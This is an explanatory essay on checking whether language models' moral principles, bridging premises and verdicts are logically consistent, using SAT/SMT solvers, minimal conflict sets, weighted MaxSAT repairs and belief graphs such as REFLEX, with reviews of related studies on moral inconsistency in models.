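The tester starts by giving each basic claim about a case a variable that is either true or false. The meat example needs two: s for "buying factory-farmed meat causes suffering that serves no need", and w for "buying it is wrong". The principle covers every act, but a test has a finite list of cases, so the tester can write the principle out once for each. This gives three labelled constraints:

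- P, the principle: if s, then w;
- B, the bridging premise: s;
- V, the verdict that the purchase is permissible: not w.

Two variables allow four combinations of truth values:

| s | w | P | B | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | holds | holds | fails |
| true | false | fails | holds | holds |
| false | false | holds | fails | holds |
| false | true | holds | fails | fails |

Every row contains a failure, so the three answers can't all be true. Each row with a single failure shows one way to remove the conflict. A solver gets the same result without building the table, which for 300 variables would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows.

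*Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2025), a set of lectures by one of the solver's developers, explains that when constraints contradict each other, Z3 can return a set of labelled constraints that is sufficient for the contradiction. This set never includes unlabelled constraints. If the tester adds the premise about farming as an unlabelled background fact, Z3 will return only the principle and the verdict, as if they contradicted each other directly. The tester should therefore label everything that the model could reject. Only definitions and facts that the case stipulates can safely go unlabelled.

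### What SAT and SMT solvers do

A *SAT solver* (short for "satisfiability") works with variables that are true or false. It tries a value for one variable and works out what follows. For instance, if s is true and P holds, w has to be true, which breaks V. When a choice leads to a contradiction like this, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a constraint forbidding that combination. It then goes back and continues the search without repeating that combination.

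An *SMT solver* also handles numbers and other structures. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where a theory is a set of rules for some subject, such as arithmetic. *SMT Unsat Core Minimization* (Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski, 2016) describes SMT as a combination of a SAT solver and decision procedures for such theories. Suppose a model outputs the claim that at least 60% of a library budget should go to the busy branches, and elsewhere the claim that at least half should go to the small ones. A SAT solver treats these as two unrelated variables and finds no conflict. An SMT solver's arithmetic procedure calculates that the shares would add up to at least 110% and rules out the combination. *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers* (Bjørner and Nachmanson) describes how Z3, an SMT solver, combines procedures for different subjects around one SAT solver.

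Each extra variable doubles the number of possible true/false combinations. No known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But soon after 2000, solvers could already handle industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables, so a few hundred moral answers should seldom cause trouble. Most of these answers have the form "if certain conditions hold, the act is wrong", which lets the solver follow the consequences without guessing. Answers about lying also share few variables with answers about meat, so the problem splits into small, separate parts.

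An SMT solver can still run out of time when principles range over an unlimited number of acts or multiply unknown quantities. A tester should report a timeout as no result, since it doesn't show that the model's answers are consistent.

### Checking a claim and its denial

To test whether a model's answers entail that the purchase is wrong, the tester adds "the purchase is not wrong" and checks whether all the statements can be true together. If they can't, either the answers entail that the purchase is wrong or they already conflict among themselves. To find out which, the tester repeats the check with "the purchase is wrong" instead. If those statements can't all be true either, the answers conflict.

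*Sequent-Prover* (2026) reports that a small language model learned this double check when researchers trained it to reason with a solver. Given a puzzle with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, the trained model tested a claim and its denial, found both impossible, and concluded that the premises were inconsistent. Before training, the model spent ten turns rewriting its program and repeating the same kinds of error. On another puzzle, the untrained model answered incorrectly because it assumed, without support, that rabbits, squirrels and turtles never overlap. The trained model used the double check and answered correctly. Translators of moral answers also add assumptions, so both checks are worth running even when one seems sufficient.

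### Shrinking a conflict

The first set of conflicting answers a solver reports often includes some that aren't needed for the conflict. *Computing Small Unsatisfiable Cores in Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a 2014 paper, explains that rerunning the solver on that set can reduce it. But to guarantee that the set is minimal, a program has to test whether each answer in it is needed.

*Deletion-based search* finds a minimal conflict set by removing answers one at a time. Suppose the solver reports a conflict among P, B, V, "hens can feel pain" and "lying to a friend is wrong". The program removes the answer about lying and checks whether the other four can all hold. They can't, so the conflict doesn't depend on that answer and the program discards it. Next it removes P. The remaining three answers can all hold, so P is necessary for the conflict and the program puts it back. Removing the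 answer about hens leaves the conflict in place, so the program discards that one too. The last two checks show that B and V are both necessary, which leaves P, B and V as the minimal conflict set.

*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) points out that the search never needs more than one check per constraint. Bjørner presents a faster method for long lists, QuickXplain, which tests about half the constraints at a time. If the only conflict among 300 answers involves three of them, QuickXplain needs a few dozen checks.

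A minimal conflict set is not always the smallest one. If there are several conflicts, the order of removal determines which one the search finds. It may return a set of 12 answers when there is also a set of three, and the smaller set would be stronger evidence of a fault. Finding the smallest set is much harder than finding a minimal one, but a tester can repeat the search with different removal orders and keep the smallest result.

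The conflict set should then go back to the translator, since the mistake may be in the formulas. *From Errors to Proofs* does this with language models that translate problems into constraints. When constraints conflict, the model receives them word for word. It can either correct a constraint that misstates the problem or leave them all unchanged because they are accurate and the problem has no solution. A moral test needs the second option too, because a translator required to always restore consistency will hide real contradictions by changing accurate formulas.

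### Listing the possible repairs

A *repair* is a set of answers whose removal leaves the rest consistent. It has to include at least one member of every conflict set, since any conflict set left whole would keep the remaining answers inconsistent. The useful repairs are the minimal ones, which remove no answer unnecessarily. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (Ijima and Yawata, 2026) defines a minimal repair as all the answers outside some *maximal* consistent set, which is a consistent set that would become inconsistent if any other answer were added.

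Suppose the tester adds a second case under the same principle. The model accepts that buying fur from caged animals causes suffering that serves no need, but calls the purchase permissible. The five answers now contain two minimal conflict sets, one about meat and one about fur, with the principle in both. The model can restore consistency by dropping the principle alone. If it keeps the principle, it has to give up one answer about meat (the bridging premise or the verdict) and one about fur, which makes four more minimal repairs.

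A standard program called MARCO finds both conflict sets and repairs. It picks a group of answers and uses the solver to check whether they can all be true together. If they can, it adds answers until adding any other would cause a contradiction, and the answers left out form a minimal repair. If they can't, it shrinks the group to a minimal conflict set. It then excludes every group that this result already settles and picks another.

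Twenty cases like the two above would produce only 20 minimal conflict sets but 1,048,577 minimal repairs, because a repair drops either the principle or one of the two answers in each case. In other problems, the number of conflict sets grows just as fast. Ijima and Yawata note that listing them all is often infeasible, so programs print results as they find them. Ijima and Yawata trained a neural network to suggest which constraints to remove next, and with its suggestions the search found more conflict sets in the same number of checks.

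Such savings matter most when each check is slow. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) replaces the solver with a language model, which judges whether a group of ordinary sentences is coherent. This avoids translation, but the model's judgements may contradict each other. Deletion-based search relies on the fact that adding a sentence to an inconsistent group can never make it consistent. A language model might call three sentences inconsistent and then accept the same three inside a longer list. The search could then discard a sentence that is necessary for the conflict, or keep one that isn't.

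### Choosing a repair by weight

One way to choose between minimal repairs is to weight each answer by how firmly the model holds it, then look for the repair with the lowest total weight. This is *weighted MaxSAT*, the problem of finding truth values that minimise the total weight of the broken constraints. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025) gives the usual form, in which *hard* constraints must hold and each *soft* constraint the solver breaks adds its weight to the total. In a moral test, definitions and stipulated facts are hard constraints, and the model's answers are soft ones.

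Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the principle about suffering, 0.6 to the bridging premise about meat and 0.8 to the verdict that buying meat is permissible. In any conflict set, the probabilities that each statement is false must add up to at least 1. Here they add up to only 0.7, so the confidences are incoherent. If the tester uses the confidences as weights, the repair that removes the least weight is to drop the bridging premise, which has a weight of 0.6.

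The fur case adds a second conflict. Its bridging premise has a weight of 0.95, and the verdict that the purchase is permissible has a weight of 0.7. On its own, this conflict is best repaired by dropping the verdict, which has the lowest weight. But repairing both cases without dropping the principle means removing a total weight of at least 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, while dropping the principle repairs both and removes only 0.9. The best repair therefore now drops the principle and keeps the bridging premise about meat, the reverse of the earlier result, even though the model's answers about meat haven't changed.

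For this to work, the principle has to be one soft constraint. If the tester writes it as two soft constraints, one for meat and one for fur, each with a weight of 0.9, then dropping both gives up a total weight of 1.8, and the solver goes back to the repair that gives up 1.3. To avoid this, the tester adds a variable p, meaning "the principle is true", and makes it soft with a weight of 0.9. The tester also adds a hard constraint for each case: if p is true and the purchase causes needless suffering, then the purchase is wrong.

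The scale of the weights matters as much as their order. A common alternative to raw confidence is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of confidence divided by doubt. A confidence of 0.9 becomes ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20, and a confidence of 0.6 becomes only 0.41. The five minimal repairs then cost:

| Answers given up | Total confidence | Total log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| the principle | 0.90 | 2.20 |
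| the premise about meat and the verdict on fur | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| both verdicts | 1.50 | 2.23 |
| both bridging premises | 1.55 | 3.35 |
| the verdict on meat and the premise about fur | 1.75 | 4.33 |

With log-odds, the repair with the lowest total keeps the principle. A good argument for this scale is that, if the five confidences were independent probabilities, that repair would leave the most probable consistent combination of truth values. The chance that only the premise about meat and the verdict on fur are false would be 8.2%, compared with 3.2% (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.7) for the principle alone. But the confidences are probably not independent, since someone who doubts that farm animals suffer much may doubt it about caged foxes too.

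The solver can prove that a model's answers conflict without weighting them, but which answer it drops depends entirely on the weights. The model's stated confidence may be a poor basis for these weights, since a model may output "90%" only because people often say it. Weighting each answer by how often the model gives it over repeated runs avoids that problem, but a model can also repeat a shallow answer very reliably.

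The tester's choice of cases also affects the result. On the raw scale, no answer can weigh more than 1, so once a principle is involved in enough conflicts, dropping it always removes less total weight than resolving those conflicts another way. Separate questions about mink, fox and rabbit fur would add three conflicts, even if the model's three verdicts express one opinion about fur. A tester can group such cases, rerun the solver with different weights, and blame a particular answer only if the result stays the same.

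A contradiction can also be repaired by weakening an answer instead of dropping it. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that asks a language model several questions about one case file and uses a solver to check the answers together. If the answers clash, the model first tries to change its latest answer or weaken what that answer commits it to, and it withdraws earlier answers only if that fails. This changes little, but an early mistake tends to survive because it came first. For a moral principle, weakening could mean adding an exception for food. That may represent the model's view better than dropping the principle, and the tester can ask whether the model accepts the exception.

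### Certifying that a dilemma is real

Researchers have already used Z3 on moral material for other purposes. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, wanted dilemmas with no easy compromise for training a language model, which became more decisive without its judgements improving. They had a larger model extract candidates from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. For each one, the extracting model wrote formulas for the situation and two competing duties. Z3 then checked that:

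- the situation allows the character to fulfil one duty;
- it allows the character to fulfil the other;
- it doesn't allow the character to fulfil both.

Of 185 candidates, 156 passed (84%). A scene from *Les Misérables* illustrates the check, though this encoding is not from the paper. A nun who never lies is hiding the fugitive Jean Valjean when a police inspector asks her whether he is there. Let t mean that she tells the inspector the truth and h that Valjean stays hidden. The situation is "if t, then not h", and the duties are t and h. She can fulfill either duty, but not both.

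The researchers also had a model invent dilemmas, and 101 of the first batch of 130 passed. In 20 of the 29 that failed, a character could fulfil both duties. Seven of these 20 had no formula for the situation. Without a formula such as "if t, then not h", the nun could tell the truth while Valjean stays hidden. The other nine failures had faulty encodings, mostly because the situation already ruled out one of the duties.

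De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks the formulas rather than the story. If the nun's duty is only to avoid lying, she might fulfil both duties by refusing to answer, but a formula that requires her to tell the truth removes this option. An encoding can also pass too easily if the extracting model writes one duty as "tell him" and the other as "do not tell him", because these conflict whatever happens in the novel.

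Like Mary's two promises, a certified dilemma is not in itself a contradiction in anyone's beliefs. The encoding treats both duties as hard constraints, so it can't express that one outweighs the other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest using weighted soft constraints for this. The weights would measure how important a duty is, not how confident a model is that the duty exists.

### A weighted vote on forum quarrels

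Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, used weighted MaxSAT to combine conflicting human judgements. They studied a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The comment with the most votes determines the official verdict. They chose 600 posts on which commenters disagreed strongly, and had GPT-5.1 identify each comment's position on four yes-or-no questions: whether the poster did harm, meant to do harm, showed empathy and apologised.

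GPT-5.1 also scored the quality of each comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 on five measures. For harm and intent, a comment's weight was the sum of its justification and deliberation scores, multiplied by its score for lack of bias. For empathy and apology, scores for ethical principle and fairness replaced justification and deliberation. Z3 found the set of answers to the four questions that minimised the total weight of broken constraints, and a fixed table converted those answers into a verdict. The poster was not at fault if they did no harm, and always at fault if they did harm intentionally. If the harm was accidental, the verdict depended on whether the poster showed empathy or apologised.

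The system's verdict differed from the top comment's in 372 of the 600 posts (62%), most often by blaming a poster whom the top comment had cleared. Munir and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning and greater logical coherence. But the solver has little logic to apply, because the setup has no hard constraints and nothing connects the four questions. On each question, it picks the side with more total weight, which simple addition would also identify. In the paper's example, one expert comment with a weight of 50 prevails over ten poor comments with a weight of 5 each, but both sides total 50.

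The stricter verdicts may come partly from the table. The calculation never uses a comment's own verdict. If every commenter thought that a woman had deliberately hurt her brother's feelings and was right to do so, the system could record intentional harm and put her at fault. A test of whether the comments were consistent would have to include their verdicts and the principles behind them as constraints.

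Munir and colleagues also report 86% agreement with human reviewers, meaning the system's verdict matched the reviewer's on 43 of 50 posts. With a sample this small, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%. The reviewers didn't know Reddit's verdict or the solver's answers to the four questions, but it is unclear from the paper whether they saw the system's verdict. Only one reviewer judged each post, so the data don't show how often reviewers would have agreed with each other. The paper doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with Reddit on the same posts, which would show whether the system matched them more often than the top comment did. Munir and colleagues call the result a consistency check and say the reviewers are not an unbiased moral standard.

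### Testing one model against its own principles

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues check duties from novels, and Munir and colleagues combine the opinions of many people, so neither study tests one model's principles against its own verdicts. No published study seems to have asked a model for its principles, bridging premises and verdicts and then used a solver to check them all together.

The closest studies each cover part of this method. Nokhiz and colleagues translated models' moral answers into logic, but they compared replies two at a time and didn't ask the models which principles they accepted. Their 108 replies form 36 groups of three, so checking each group as a whole would have taken 36 more comparisons and could have found conflicts that appear only when all three replies are considered together. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* checks one model's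 answers jointly, but those answers aren't about morality. Other researchers have applied weighted MaxSAT to factual beliefs that a model generates itself.

A moral version would be a small problem for a solver. Twenty principles, 100 cases with one verdict each, and two bridging premises per case add up to 320 answers. Questioning the model would take longer than running the solver, because the tester has to repeat and reword each question. People would still have to read the conflict sets the solver returns.

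## Belief graphs

All 320 answers in such a test would be to questions the tester wrote. Suppose a model permits buying fur because a fur coat lasts for decades. A questionnaire that never mentions durability can show that this verdict conflicts with a principle, but it won't reveal the model's reason.

A tester can get such reasons from the model by building a *belief graph*, a network of statements that the model accepts or rejects, linked by the inferences it accepts. The tester starts with one statement and asks the model for reasons that would support it. The tester then asks whether the model accepts each reason, and whether it accepts the inference from the reasons to the statement.

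The tester needs these extra questions because a model can generate a reason and then label it false. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) found this fault in some of the 100 GPT-3 answers they read for *Maieutic Prompting*. Other explanations didn't support the answers they came with, and GPT-3 sometimes gave the same label to a statement and its negation.

Researchers developed belief graphs for factual questions, where they could check whether removing contradictions also made the answers more accurate.

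### Links from outside the model

BeliefBank (2021) already had a network of answers and a solver, but the researchers supplied the links between answers. Kassner and colleagues took 1,836 implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", from a public database of everyday facts, and removed the false ones by hand. Another 776 constraints ruled out impossible combinations, such as being both a bird and a fish. They then asked a question-answering model about 85 animals and plants and stored each answer with the model's confidence. A weighted MaxSAT solver then flipped some answers to reduce conflicts.

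The model accepted nearly every true statement, but also many absurd ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom". It classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Denying that a pine is a plant would have conflicted with several other answers, such as that it is a tree, so the solver rejected "vertebrate". Over the whole test, the solver raised the F1 score from 69.3 to 85.8 and brought consistency to about 95%.

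The solver also introduced mistakes. The model had correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Enough weak constraints linking such traits to cats added up to make the solver label a rat as a cat.

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) replaced the database with a second model that predicts whether one answer entails or contradicts another. In the paper's illustration of this system, ConCoRD, a model's first choice for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan is Tbilisi. The inference model detects a contradiction, and the solver switches Afghanistan to the second choice, Kabul. On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 score of the smaller model tested by about 8 points. The hand-gathered constraints raised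 it by only 3, possibly because ConCoRD could ignore the inference model's low-confidence links.

A moral version of either system would test a model against moral principles it may not accept. ConCoRD, for example, links two statements at a time, so its inference model has to supply the principle that connects "buying fur causes needless suffering" to "buying fur is wrong".

Mitchell and colleagues also found a problem that affects moral principles. A solver can easily reject a belief with many consequences, because a few that look false can outweigh many that look true. They adjusted the weights to favour combinations in which both the belief and its consequence are true, which consistently improved the results.

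### Asking the model for reasons on both sides

Maieutic Prompting, named after Socrates' method of questioning, gets the explanations from the model. For the claim that a war cannot have a tie, the program has GPT-3 complete both "True, because" and "False, because". It then treats each explanation as a new claim and prompts GPT-3 for reasons for and against it.

A branch ends when it reaches a statement that GPT-3 calls true while calling its negation false, or the reverse. GPT-3 failed this check on "One is a number that comes before zero" because it also accepted that one comes after zero. The program removes branches that never reach a statement that passes the check. This leaves a tree of at most 18 explanations, and a solver chooses the truth values that fit them best. On one set of factual claims, this method was 85.2% accurate, compared with 60.3% for an ordinary prompt.

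Asking for reasons on both sides suits moral questions, because a model that has just given a verdict may well produce only reasons that support it. But Jung and colleagues did not ask GPT-3 whether each explanation implied the answer. Each link also had only one premise, so a principle and a bridging premise could not together support a verdict.

### How REFLEX works

REFLEX, which Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) describe in *Language Models with Rationality*, removes both limits. One of its multiple-choice science questions asks whether heating ice changes its chemical make-up, leaves a puddle or makes it even colder. The program works as follows:

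1. It turns each option into a statement, such as "heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. It asks the model whether the statement is true, and records the answer and the model's confidence.
3. It writes the negation, "heating ice will not leave a puddle", and adds a constraint that exactly one of the two should be true. It investigates the negation in the same way as the original.
4. It asks the model for reasons that would together imply the statement. Here they are that heating ice will make it melt and that melting will result in a puddle.
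5. It asks how confident the model is that these reasons imply the statement.
6. It repeats the process for each reason, down to a depth of five levels.
7. It adds a constraint that at least one option must be right, and a weaker one that no more than one should be.
8. It has a MaxSAT solver find the cheapest way to reduce the conflicts. Flipping a label costs the model's confidence in that label, and breaking an inference costs its confidence in the inference.

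REFLEX then discards any inference that still conflicts with the labels, so the final graph contains no contradictions.

In the ice example, the model first rejected the statement about the puddle, but it accepted both reasons and the inference from them, and it rejected the statement's negation. Changing its answer about the puddle carried a lower penalty than changing everything that supported the statement, so the solver flipped only that label and reached the correct answer.

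The graphs average more than 350 nodes according to the main text and about 600 according to the appendix. Each call to the model took about two seconds, so building a graph one call at a time took several minutes. The solver then took less than a millisecond.

### More consistent, but hardly more accurate

The researchers tested REFLEX on three sets of science questions. Consistency here means 1 minus the violation rate.

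| Question set | Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The changes in accuracy amount to about two more right answers on the first set, five more on the second and two fewer on the third. BeliefBank improved accuracy far more, probably because its constraints added true information from outside the model. In REFLEX, the reasons and inferences come from the same model as the answers, so the model's false beliefs can overturn its true ones.

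Much of the gain in consistency came from the simplest constraints, those between a statement and its negation. On the EntailmentBank questions that Kassner and colleagues used for development, consistency rose from 87.5% to 96.1%. It reached only 90.4% without the negation constraints, but 93.8% without the inferences from reasons to conclusions. A tester who can't build a whole graph should at least ask about negations.

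The researchers also examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked an important rule. For example, one question asked which organ a human cannot survive losing: the liver, a lung or a kidney. REFLEX chose the lung because the model never produced the rule that people can live with one lung. In about 30% of the questions, the solver failed to correct false beliefs. For instance, the model assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so REFLEX wrongly concluded that deltas always provide fresh water.

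Three other causes each affected about 10%:

- **Bad inferences.** From "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" and "breathing is a kind of movement", the model inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.
- **Ambiguous wording.** The expected answer to one question was that mountain glaciers could always provide fresh water. The model took "always" literally and objected that glaciers will not always be there.
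- **Several defensible answers.** A beach ball can be filled with oxygen, but also with water.

These proportions come from one 11-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. Newer models probably store more facts about river deltas, but there is less reason to expect them to always produce the one consideration that matters.

### Later work

Most successors from 2025 and 2026 graph something other than a model's own reasons. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (Huntsman, 2025) uses a language model to extract claims from a human argument and rate how well each related pair fits together, from −1 to 1. A program then splits the claims into two groups so that as many conflicts as possible are between claims in different groups.

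One of Huntsman's examples is partly moral. In the Melian Dialogue, Athens tells the small island of Melos that the strong dominate and the weak endure, and the Melians appeal to justice. The program's division of 12 claims mostly separates the two sides, though it puts one claim from each side with the opponents. The score doesn't show which group to accept, because swapping "accepted" and "rejected" leaves it unchanged. Huntsman breaks the tie with an established fact when one is available, but the Melian Dialogue supplies none. Ratings of pairs can also miss conflicts that appear only when three statements are considered together. The claims belong to Athens and Melos, so the graph doesn't test what the language model accepts.

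REFLEX accepts a model's "yes" as evidence that it holds a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a more demanding test. If a model acts as if it holds a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should largely predict its responses to many different prompts. If no such number does, a "yes" to one prompt is weak evidence of how the model will respond to the others.

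*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models rarely meet its formal standard of coherence exactly. It also reports that two statements with similar support on their own can differ in how easily new context changes the model's answer. REFLEX's flipping costs depend only on confidence in each statement, so they don't capture this difference. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) also uses BeliefBank's notion of belief, but tries to correct the model itself through further training.

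No one seems to have published a belief graph of a model's own moral beliefs. In the closest study, Nokhiz and colleagues themselves supplied some of the links between moral answers. One conflict in the study depends on the assumption that respecting someone's right to the truth is the same duty as telling the truth. To build a belief graph, researchers would ask the model whether the two duties are the same.

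### A small moral graph

Suppose that Ben tells his friend Ana in confidence that he cheated in his final nursing exam. A tester asks a model whether it would be wrong for Ana to report him, and builds a graph in REFLEX's way, with invented confidences:

| Label | Statement | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | It would be wrong for Ana to report Ben. | no | 0.60 |
| not V | It would not be wrong for Ana to report Ben. | yes | 0.75 |
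| P1 | Betraying a friend's confidence is wrong. | yes | 0.90 |
| B1 | Reporting Ben would betray a friend's confidence. | yes | 0.95 |
| R1 | P1 and B1 imply V. | yes | 0.80 |
| P2 | Reporting someone who endangers patients is not wrong. | yes | 0.85 |
| B2 | Ben endangers patients. | yes | 0.70 |
| R2 | P2 and B2 imply not V. | yes | 0.90 |

The model accepts the premises of both inferences but the conclusion of only one. It accepts P1, B1 and R1 but rejects V, so its violation rate on these two inferences is 50%. With the opposite verdict, it would violate R2 instead, and the rate would still be 50%. If the inferences are strict, a model that accepts both arguments contradicts itself whatever its verdict on Ana.

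A solver that treats the link between V and its negation as a hard constraint has several ways to remove the conflict:

- discard R1, at a cost of 0.80;
- reject P1, at 0.90;
- reject B1, at 0.95;
- call the report wrong and deny that Ben endangers patients, at 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.70 = 2.05.

The solver therefore discards R1. The repaired graph still contains the principle about friends' confidences but no longer connects it to Ana's decision. If the model had been 95% confident in R1, the solver would instead have marked P1, the principle that betraying a friend's confidence is wrong, as false.

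Neither repair describes a model that takes Ross's view, on which the betrayal counts against reporting Ben but the danger to patients counts for more. The tester can represent this view by splitting R1 into two inferences:

- P1, read as a pro tanto principle, and B1 imply that there is a moral reason against reporting Ben.
- If there is such a reason and nothing outweighs it, reporting Ben is wrong.

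As with lying, the tester asks the model, before it gives a verdict, whether anything outweighs the reason. If the model says the danger to patients outweighs it, its answers are consistent and need no repair. If the model says nothing does, its rejection of V is a real violation. R2 needs the same check, because P2 may also have exceptions.

### What changes from science to ethics

Inferences in science questions have exceptions too, as in the rat example, but moral inferences have them so often that long chains become unreliable. If each step in a five-step chain held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%. A shallow graph with explicit questions about exceptions is therefore safer than one as deep as REFLEX's.

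The larger difference is that nobody can look up the correct moral labels. A tester can check the solver's answer about ice by heating some, and can investigate factual premises such as B2, but no experiment shows whether the solver should give up P1 or R1. The failure analysis of REFLEX began with 50 answers that the researchers knew were wrong, and testers have no such list for a moral graph.

That makes missing reasons especially hard to notice. If the model never mentions that Ben has to pass another exam before he can treat patients, the graph will still look complete, and no wrong answer will reveal the gap. To find missing reasons, the tester can collect reasons from people and other models, then ask the tested model whether it accepts them.

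The solver's settings pose a similar problem. REFLEX has nine, which the researchers tuned on science questions with known answers. Some of them rescale the model's confidence c into the penalties the solver uses. The penalty is exp(9(c − 1)) for flipping a label and 1.02 × exp(36(c − 1)) for breaking an inference. At a confidence of 0.90, the penalty is therefore 0.41 for a label but only 0.03 for an inference. An inference needs a confidence of about 0.97 to match that label's penalty.

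With these settings, the solver could discard R1 at almost no penalty. The settings may suit the model they were tuned for, whose raw scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, but a moral test has no correct answers to tune them on.

### Measuring contradictions before removing them

REFLEX leaves the language model unchanged, so the model alone will still answer no when asked whether heating ice leaves a puddle. Kassner and colleagues say that the final graph faithfully explains the answer of the combined system of model and solver, but they make no claim about how the model itself reasons.

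The repair may be useful to someone who wants advice from the combined system, but a tester measuring the model's consistency needs the labels from before the repair. On EntailmentBank, the repair lowered the violation rate from 13.0% to 3.9%, so a tester who saw only the repaired labels would report less than a third of the model's true rate. They might also blame the model for mistakes it didn't make, such as calling a rat a cat or denying that betrayal is wrong.

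*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* handles this better by giving separate scores for a model's original answers, for answers that a solver has checked, and for repaired ones. In one comparison, 62% of DeepSeek-R1's original sets of answers were consistent, against 92% after checking and 97% after repair. (Another table in the paper starts the same model at 56% and doesn't explain the difference.)

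Even the checking step changes answers, by replacing a conflicting answer with "unknown". A set averages about five questions, so one replacement in each newly consistent set should raise the share of "unknown" answers by about six percentage points. The paper reports a rise of one point. Other answers may have changed from "unknown" to a definite answer, but readers can't tell without a list of the changes.

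A moral test should therefore record the original label, the model's confidence and the repaired label for every statement, and calculate the violation rate from the original labels. This rate is still hard to compare between models, because each model produces its own graph. A model that offers only safe, obvious reasons has fewer chances to be inconsistent than one that mentions everything relevant to Ana's decision. To compare models fairly, the tester can combine the statements and inferences from all their graphs into one list and ask every model about every item.

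The solver's proposed changes can still suggest further questions. If the solver discards R1, the tester can show the model its answers about Ana and ask which one to withdraw. The model may withdraw a different answer from the one the solver discarded, or respond that P1 was never meant to hold without exception.

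## What tests on language models have found

The answers about Ana and Ben are invented. Researchers who ask real models moral questions have seldom tested entailment. They usually collect two kinds of answer, such as ratings of general values and ratings of particular acts, and measure how well the two match. A poor match may come from a contradiction, but it may also come from a missing bridging premise or from questions about different things.

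### General values and particular acts

*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two tests from moral psychology. In the first, a questionnaire, the models judged how relevant considerations such as unfairness are to right and wrong. In the second, they judged how wrong the acts were in 68 short vignettes, each showing a violation of one basic value. In one vignette, a student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam.

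Both models were reasonably consistent within each test compared with people, but the general values they endorsed in one test did not match the acts they condemned in the other. Nunes and colleagues call this mismatch hypocrisy. They give the example of Alex, who says that unfairness is highly relevant to moral judgments but rates copying in an exam "not at all wrong".

Alex's apparently contradictory answers may be consistent, because the questionnaire shows only that he gives unfairness some moral weight, which is a pro tanto principle. He would contradict himself only if he also accepted that copying is unfair and that nothing outweighs or excuses the unfairness here. Nunes and colleagues say they assume broad agreement that such vignettes violate fairness, but a tester could ask the models whether they agree.

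Less extreme answers are harder to interpret. A model may give unfairness the highest rating for relevance and call copying "somewhat wrong". The test includes no principle specifying how wrong an act must be if it violates a very relevant value, so the two sets of ratings can correlate weakly without any contradiction. They can also correlate strongly when there is a contradiction, since a model could rank the vignettes exactly as its values suggest and still call a clear injustice "not at all wrong".

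An older result has a similar gap. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) found that Delphi, an early system for moral judgements, agreed with no statement in favour of instrumental harm (harming someone as a means to a good end), yet answered "It's ok" to a trolley problem. In the usual version, someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The one person's death is a side effect, not the means of saving the five, so a principle against instrumental harm need not condemn the diversion.

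*Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024) comes closer to showing a real conflict because it compares two rankings of the same acts. When asked directly, GPT-4 ranked abuse as worse than harassment, whether the victim was a man or a woman, but its answers to moral dilemmas implied a different ranking. The dilemmas add circumstances that the direct question leaves out, so a tester would still have to check whether GPT-4 treats those circumstances as relevant.

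### Declared values and multiple-choice advice

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, tested ten models and 47 people. They used a questionnaire in which respondents rate how much the person in each of 40 short portraits is "like me". The ratings produce scores for ten values, including tradition, security and benevolence. They then built 15,000 multiple-choice questions from 3,000 Reddit posts, mostly requests for advice. Each question offers four actions, each written to express a different value.

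The correlation between a value's questionnaire score and how often respondents chose it was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Squaring these figures shows that the questionnaire accounts for about 10% of the variation in the models' choices and 17% in the people's. Because a profile has only ten values, a single correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the difference doesn't show that models are less consistent than people.

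The questions may explain much of the gap. In one, a separated mother learns that her three-year-old son will meet his father's new partner, although the parents had agreed to discuss such a step first. She can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on how much the boy will enjoy a bouncy castle, or remind the father of the family's traditions. Most people would recommend the meeting because it is better advice, whatever they think of tradition or pleasure, so the choice reveals little about their values.

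The averages fit this explanation. All ten models made almost the same choices overall, with a correlation of at least 0.99 between any two. Their average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the people's average choices, although individual people varied greatly.

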